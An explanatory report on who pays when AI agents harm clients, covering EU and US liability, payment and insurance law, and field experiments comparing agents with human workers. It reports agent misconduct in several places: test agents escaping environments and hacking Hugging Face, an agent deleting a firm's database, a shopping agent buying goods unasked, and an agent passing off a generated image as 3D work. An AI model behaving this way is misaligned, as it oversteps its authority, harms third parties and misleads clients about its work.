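Under product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the EU's original directive, from 1985, covers software. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and its preamble mentions AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

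The directive works through national laws and makes several changes that matter for agents:

- A model developer can be liable as the manufacturer of a component. A deployer that sells an agent under its own name, or substantially modifies one, can count as a manufacturer too.
- A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that it introduces through later updates, or fails to fix with security updates, while the software is under its control.
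- If an attacker exploits a defect, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the injured person by pointing to the attacker.
- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or its effect was likely can benefit from a presumption as well.

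The last two changes address a problem that every client of an agent faces, since the deployer and its vendors hold the logs.

However, the directive covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Under the preamble, purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination is not enough for a claim by itself. A patient might have a claim if a health agent injured them by recommending the wrong dose, and so might someone whose family photographs an agent deleted. The investor who lost £8,000 would not, nor would a wrongly rejected borrower. The car rental firms that lost access to their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database would also have no claim, because they are businesses and used the data professionally.

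The new rules will therefore change little for most of the work that agents now do for clients. The old rules also still apply to software already on the market, unless a company modifies it so substantially that it counts as a new product. Replacing an agent's model might be a large enough change, but courts have not yet decided.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025. Clients with financial losses still have to rely on national law.

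In the United States, whether software counts as a product varies by state and case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, and the parties later settled. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive on ten counts, including strict liability and negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

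### Getting an unwanted payment back

Payment law often gives clients a faster remedy than a lawsuit, but it depends on whose agent made the payment.

The customer whose bank's agent paid her £900 rent twice had consented to only one payment. In Britain and the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after it learns of the problem. Under American rules, an incorrect transfer from a consumer's account is an error that the bank must investigate, usually within ten business days, or longer if it provisionally returns the money.

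If an impostor talks the bank's agent into sending the money, the payment is also unauthorised. The customer generally gets her money back, though in Britain and the EU she can lose this protection through fraud or gross negligence. In the United States, she can lose at most $50 on a stolen credit card. On a stolen debit card, she can lose up to $50 if she reports the theft within two business days and up to $500 if she reports it later. She can lose more if an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days.

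A customer has much less protection if her own shopping agent buys something she didn't want. American law treats a debit transfer as authorised if she gave her card or login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Lawmakers wrote these rules, which refer to a "person", long before software could shop. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for such mistakes "murky". When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, his bank could have argued that he authorised the charge by giving Operator access to his account. He could have replied that he had only asked for a search.

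Returning the goods may be easier than arguing about whether the agent had authority to buy them. Consumers in Britain and the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, although perishable food such as eggs is exempt. An American with a credit card can dispute a charge for goods she refused to accept.

None of these rules covers every loss. A refund of the second £900 doesn't compensate a customer who missed another bill because her account was empty, so she would have to claim that loss from the bank separately. An investor whose agent made a bad trade has no payment to reverse, because the broker's system sent the money where it was supposed to.

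### Whether insurers cover the loss

A client usually can't claim on a deployer's insurance directly, but the policy can determine whether a small firm has the money to pay her. Most business policies predate agents and don't mention them. Wrong advice would typically fall under professional liability cover, a data theft under cyber cover, and an injury under general liability cover. Fraud policies may leave a gap, because some cover a transfer that a criminal tricked an employee into making, and an insurer could argue that an AI agent isn't an employee.

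Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to remove generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer their own exclusions. WR Berkley's would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time.

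Some insurers sell dedicated cover for AI failures. In 2025, the start-up Armilla introduced a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than the insurer expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could pay for the resulting claims. It might not pay for claims from the 5% of answers the insurer already expected to be wrong, so the deployer would have to budget for those.

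Both reactions are understandable. An insurer can absorb one firm's mistake, but a faulty update to a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurers also have little data on past losses for setting prices.

### What American regulators expect of firms

On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, said that businesses that give software the power to act remain responsible when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026). According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson compared agents to tools and objected to human-like language that might shield companies from liability. He also wants regulators to use existing law before Congress passes new laws.

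Ferguson had earlier opposed broad enforcement against AI companies. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, and under his leadership the agency later cancelled that order. The two positions are compatible because Rytr supplied a tool that its customers might have misused, whereas a deployer uses its own agent.

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR became public five days after his remarks. It reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data, and cases in which agents escaped test environments. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls it the first major American regulatory action since reports of such incidents. The investigation concerns developers more than the shops and banks that use their models, but Ferguson's principle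 applies to both. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied.

An individual client can't sue under the FTC Act, so she has to rely on the FTC to enforce it. A 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to obtain refunds for consumers.

FINRA takes a similar position on brokerage firms. Ruppert writes that its rules are "intended to be technology neutral" and that they, like the securities laws, still apply when firms use generative AI. So a broker must supervise its agent's work and recommend investments in the client's best interest, whether an employee or an agent writes the recommendation. If the investor with the £8,000 loss were American, she would probably bring her claim in FINRA's arbitration system. FINRA's position gives her no new rights, but it prevents the broker from treating the agent as a special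 case.

### Hacking law and the problem of intent

An agent can also harm people by breaking into computer systems, as OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026 when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that reports of the attack would read like a criminal confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack.

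Ohm objects only to relying on criminal statutes that lawmakers wrote for human offenders. He doesn't think companies escape liability altogether, since state negligence and product liability law may apply, and so may bans on unfair or deceptive practices.

Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, also told Johnson he would not bring a charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, disagrees. He argues that after several such attacks, a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents could do.

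Kajunju's argument would be strong in a negligence case, where the question is what a careful company would have foreseen. It is weaker under the hacking statute. Department of Justice policy requires proof that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, and a company's knowledge that agents sometimes break into systems does not establish that it knew they were breaking into a particular one.

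Intent is easier to show when a company deliberately sends an agent to a website. Perplexity's shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request, and in March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked it because Amazon had not given permission. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit. If the ruling stands, a client's consent won't be enough to let her agent use her account on another company's website.

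### California's suit against OpenAI

People who have no business relationship with an AI company have the hardest claims to win, because they have no contract and may have suffered only financial loss. A suit that California filed on 16 November 2026 will test how far the law protects them. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about this, and lost control of agents in at least 80 incidents. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

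California relies on two laws in its suit against OpenAI. Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably endangers the public, so the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to any particular victim. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits illegal, unfair and fraudulent business practices. California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the risky practices, and impose civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI has produced since the attack.

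A victory for California would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face or anyone whose data the agents reached. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a separate suit by the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also seeks a ban on unauthorised access instead of damages. Both cases concern agents in tests, not agents that serve clients, but they could help later claimants by establishing what a developer should have foreseen and which precautions it should have taken.

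### Strict liability or fault

Under a fault rule, a company pays for harm its agent causes only if the company was careless, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The difference matters most for harm that reasonable precautions would not have prevented.

Suppose an investment adviser's agent gives 10,000 recommendations a year. Without extra checks, 100 of them are wrong and each of these costs clients £500, for a total loss of £50,000. A check that costs £20,000 would prevent half of this loss, so a careful adviser should buy it. A second check would prevent the other half but costs £40,000, more than the £25,000 it would save. A court applying a fault rule would probably not call the adviser careless for leaving out the second check.

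Under either rule, the adviser has a reason to buy the first check and skip the second. Clients bear the remaining £25,000 of losses under a fault rule, but the adviser bears them under strict liability. This difference can also affect whether the adviser uses an agent at all. If the agent saves £40,000 a year in wages, the adviser gains £20,000 under a fault rule after paying for the first check, and clients lose £25,000. The agent therefore does more harm than good if employees would have made no such mistakes, but only strict liability gives the adviser a reason to consider those losses when deciding whether to use it.

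Strict liability also spares clients from proving carelessness inside a system they can't examine. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI with blasting and nuclear waste, for which the law already imposes strict liability because some danger remains after every precaution. LawAI makes a related argument that the responsible parties should, by default, bear the costs of attacks on critical infrastructure.

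The best argument for a fault rule is that, for many agent decisions, it isn't obvious what counts as harm. It is clear whether a blast has damaged a house, but a refused loan hurts the applicant even if the refusal was correct. Under strict liability, a court would still have to decide whether the agent made a mistake, so the rule would remove less of the dispute than its supporters hope. A fault rule also rewards a firm that tests its agent well, because the firm can use those tests in its defence. And if firms had to pay for every agent error but only for careless human ones, they might keep people in jobs that an agent would do more safely. The usual rule that employers pay for their employees' carelessness reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it.

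At the Senate hearing, several Republicans warned against falling behind China, while Josh Hawley called for AI companies to pay for the damage they cause. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill he announced would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. This is narrower than the strict liability suggested by his summary, "If you break it, you pay for it." Recklessness is normally harder to prove than ordinary negligence, so a client would gain little from the bill if courts already accepted her negligence claim.

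Ohm's proposal is stricter but covers fewer cases. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The comparison with blasting works best in these cases, because the harm is plain and may be too large for a victim to bear. His proposal would not help the investor with the £8,000 loss. For everyday financial harm, a narrower change might help more. For example, once a client shows that a deployer's agent made a mistake, the deployer could be required to show that it took reasonable care. The client would no longer have to investigate a system she can't see, and a careful firm could still defend itself.

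## Are agents riskier than the people they replace?

Whether agents are riskier depends on the task and on how much harm one fault can do. In direct comparisons, agents have matched or beaten people at some narrow tasks and done worse at others. Nearly all these comparisons measure average results, which can hide the danger most particular to agents, that a single fault can affect thousands of clients on the same day.

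### The case for using agents

Employees also misread policies, tire towards the end of a shift, treat some clients worse than others and give passwords to impostors. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 43% of support chats at the Chinese shopping site Taobao in August 2024, the customer contacted support again about the same problem within a week. People handled more than 98% of those chats from start to finish.

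Refusing to use an agent can also hurt clients, because some will wait or go without help. Suppose 1,000 customers call a bank on a busy day. Its staff answer 700 of the calls and get 2% wrong, so 686 customers get a right answer, 14 get a wrong one and 300 give up. An agent that answers all 1,000 calls and gets 5% wrong gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones.

The agent helps 264 more customers and misleads 36 more, so it does more good than harm unless a wrong answer harms a customer over seven times as much as a right one helps her. A wrong answer about opening hours almost certainly doesn't do that much harm, but a wrong answer about whether a message from "the bank" is a scam could.

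### The case for caution

One flaw in an agent can reach far more clients than a careless clerk ever deals with.

An agent's errors may also be harder to predict than a person's. A manager can usually guess which cases a new employee will get wrong, and give the long, complicated ones to somebody else. That works less well if an agent fails at simple tasks and succeeds at hard ones. The confidence agents report is also often a poor guide to which cases they got wrong.

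An employee who harms a client can lose her job or professional licence, which gives her a reason to be careful. An agent faces no such penalty, and the deployer's liability helps only if the client discovers the harm.

### Job interviews in the Philippines

Some of the best evidence in favour of agents comes from recruitment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the experiment randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or the applicant's choice of the two.

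The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Everyone who completed the interview then had to take a test of English and reasoning. A human recruiter reviewed the results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applications | AI interviewer (40,103) | Human interviewer (13,557) |
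|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

PSG's recruiters hadn't expected these results. Only 15% of those surveyed predicted that the agent would lead to more offers, and 61% thought its interviews would be worse. The gain in the last row came from more offers and from more people turning up after they accepted one. It isn't evidence that the agent found more loyal workers, because about 82% of the people who started the job in each group stayed for a month.

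The agent's interviews covered a median of nine topics, while the recruiters' covered five. In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute much of the benefit to consistency, because differences between interviewers make it harder to compare applicants. They also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

Other explanations are possible. The agent could interview applicants sooner, which matters when they are applying to several firms at once. Recruiters also scored their own interviews in one group and the agent's in the other, and may have been harder on applicants they had spoken to. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that applicants can gain an advantage in an automated conversation from a way of speaking unrelated to the job.

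Most applicants didn't seem to mind the agent. Of those who made a choice, 78% picked it, perhaps because they could schedule the interview when it suited them. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group (62 reports) reported gender discrimination by their interviewer, compared with 5.98% in the human group (22 reports). Only 14% of invited applicants completed the survey.

The agent had technical problems in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. Recruiters took about twice as long to review its interviews as those conducted by people, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

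The experiment shows that, in this kind of hiring, an agent can gather information for a decision at least as well as people do. It doesn't show that an agent should make the decision, because recruiters made all the decisions. It also can't show which group had more wrongful rejections, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

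### Customer service at Alibaba

Taobao's owner, Alibaba, ran a field experiment in which an agent dealt with customers directly. Developers had built the agent to handle standard problems, which made up about 6% of chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 support workers to supervise the agent on those chats while handling the rest themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. The experiment lasted 17 days in August 2024, and the two groups' chats totaled 680,676, including those from a two-week period before the agent started.

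On the standard problems, chats in the agent group were 16.8% shorter and customers were about equally likely to make contact again, but they rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Wang, Zhu and colleagues then sorted the agent's chats by how they went and compared each kind with similar chats that people had handled alone.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
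|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The supervisor chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

When the agent finished a chat alone, it was much faster than a person and apparently solved the problem as often, but customers rated it far lower. Wang, Zhu and colleagues think its communication style is the likely reason. Some customers may also have received a poor answer and given up, which would lower the rating without adding a repeat contact. Only 17% of chats in the experiment received a rating.

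The worst results came when a worker took over from the agent after the customer had become frustrated. In these chats, workers replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. Alibaba apparently paid them by the number of standard chats, with no quality bonus, so they had little financial reason to try harder. But this row probably exaggerates the agent's share of the blame, because some customers would have been angry whoever answered. The overall fall of 0.41 points avoids this problem because it compares the two randomly assigned groups.

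Other customers benefited slightly. Workers who supervised the agent finished their remaining chats 1.8% faster and received ratings 0.09 points higher, probably because they had more attention to spare. Across all chats, service became 3.2% faster with no clear change in quality.

This agent is more than two years old, and newer ones may communicate better. The experiment also didn't check whether answers and refund amounts were correct. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a registered experiment due to end in October 2026, compares agents and people more directly by having hired students bring inquiries to both.

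The comparison also depends on which people an agent replaces, because an agent that is better than the average employee may still be worse than the employee a client would otherwise have reached. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes another Alibaba experiment, in which workers got an AI assistant but still dealt with customers themselves. The assistant made the weakest fifth of workers about 12% faster but the best fifth about 9% slower. Among the best fifth's customers, the rate of repeat contact within ten minutes also rose by about 3.5 percentage points.

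### Calls about overdue debts

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to make overdue payments. Having people take over after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original overdue payment and were more likely to miss later ones.

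The lender lost money, but the effect on borrowers is less obvious. Some may have escaped pressure to pay a debt before buying food, while others may have ended up with extra fees and a worse credit record. How well an agent performs for its deployer isn't a reliable measure of whether it helps or harms the client.

### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that gives agents real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. It contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The score is the share of projects in which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

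When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic announced the next major improvement on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* and published the new model's results on its product page, *Claude Fable*.

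| Model | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% means that a client who gave it all these projects would have got professional-quality work on about two in five. The agent couldn't necessarily replace two in five freelancers, though. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, whereas a freelancer often has to find out what the client wants.

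In another respect, the test sets a high bar for agents. It compares their work with work a professional has finished, but a client who hires a stranger may get late or poor work, or none at all. A second freelancer's work would also lose some of these comparisons.

The test provides some evidence that agents' errors are harder to predict than people's. In the July results, agents did no worse on projects that had taken the professionals longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A client therefore can't use the time a job would take a person to judge whether an agent will manage it.

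Some failures were also hard to see. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and untextured. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work. An AI judge used by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.3%.

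### Impostors at a human help desk

The closest human counterpart to the attack on Meta's support assistant is a hack alleged in a lawsuit by Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products. Clorox had hired the IT company Cognizant to run its help desk. According to the complaint, a hacker phoned the desk several times on 11 August 2023, asked for new passwords and got them without an identity check. "Cognizant handed the credentials right over," Clorox wrote in the complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

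Clorox alleges that Cognizant repeatedly assured it that staff were following the agreed procedure. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), the procedure also required staff to email the employee and her manager after a reset. Clorox had to pause manufacturing and process orders by hand for weeks. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* reports that Clorox wants $380 million in damages, including $49 million for repairing its systems.

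Cognizant rejects the blame. According to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, its spokesman, Jeff DeMarrais, called Clorox's security "inept" and said Clorox had hired Cognizant for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed. Clorox replies that recordings of the calls prove its case.

If the allegations are true, a person at a help desk can be as easy to fool as an agent. Clorox had a written rule requiring an identity check, and people skipped it. Meta's software failed to carry out a check that the company thought was in place. A check enforced in code would have prevented the failure at Clorox, whether a person or an agent answered the phone.

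The number of accounts affected is also a poor measure of the damage. The attack on Meta's assistant affected thousands of accounts, whereas a few passwords were allegedly enough to stop production at Clorox. People can be held responsible, but this doesn't happen automatically. Almost two years after the Clorox attack, Clorox and Cognizant, which ran its help desk, were still arguing about whose job it had been to prevent it.

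### Firms that brought people back

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, and its members said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*.

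The bank reversed the cuts on 21 August and apologised to the workers. It said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", the Cootamundra Herald reports, and confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to think it no longer needed the jobs.

The bank did not say that the bot had given customers wrong answers. The bot may have handled simple calls well while the total amount of work still grew. The bank's mistake was to cut staff before it knew how many it would need, which would have made customers wait longer. The bank did not give up on AI. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports further cuts, although automation directly affected only six of the positions.

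The payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024 but later brought people back because the agents struggled with complex problems, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. Such cases show that replacing staff can fail, but not how often it does, because companies whose agents work well rarely make the news for it.

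### Equal averages, different worst days

Suppose a bank can use either employees or an agent to handle its 10,000 cases a day. Each employee gets 1% of cases wrong, independently of the others. The agent normally gets 0.5% wrong, but on one day in 100, a fault such as a bad update raises its error rate to 50.5%.

| | Employees | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a normal day | About 100 | About 50 |
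| Errors on the worst day | About 130 in a typical year | About 5,050 |
| Average errors per day | 100 | 100 |

The agent averages 100 mistakes a day (0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 5,050), the same as the employees. On 99 days out of 100 it makes half as many mistakes as they do, but on its worst day it makes nearly 40 times as many as they do on theirs. A 30-day trial would have a 74% chance of missing the fault (0.99<sup>30</sup>), and the bank would then conclude that the agent makes half as many mistakes as the employees.

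For any one client, the risk is 1% with either the employees or the agent. The agent's bad day matters because the bank can correct only a limited number of errors at once. If its staff can fix 200 cases a day, they can correct all the employees' mistakes on the day they happen, but they would need more than a month to catch up after the agent's bad day. A client whose rent money had gone to the wrong account might lose her home in that time, though a client waiting for a £5 refund would hardly notice.

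In general, if *n* cases each have a probability *p* of error, and the errors on any two cases have a correlation of *ρ*, the daily number of errors has a standard deviation of

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

With 10,000 cases and a 1% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 10 if errors are independent. It rises to about 100 if the correlation between errors is 0.01, and to about 500 in the agent example, where the correlation is 0.25. When there are many clients, even a slight tendency for errors to occur together therefore makes the total number of errors much more variable.

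Employees' errors aren't fully independent either, because employees read the same policy manual. If the manual is wrong, most of them will be wrong too, though some may notice and ask about it. But when the rule is correct, a hundred people seldom misread it in the same way.

Consistency makes an agent dangerous, but it can also be the agent's main advantage. Jabarian and Henkel's AI interviewer seems to have helped because it treated applicants more uniformly than dozens of recruiters did. If one of its questions had disadvantaged people with a certain accent, the same uniformity would have spread that disadvantage across more than 40,000 applications.

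A staged release limits the damage from a shared fault. If the bank first gives each update to 5% of its clients and notices the fault within a day, the bad day produces about 300 errors instead of 5,050. The agent would then make about half as many errors as the employees on average, although its worst day would still be more than twice as bad as theirs. A staged release works only for faults introduced by an update, so it wouldn't help if the agent relied on an outdated price list.
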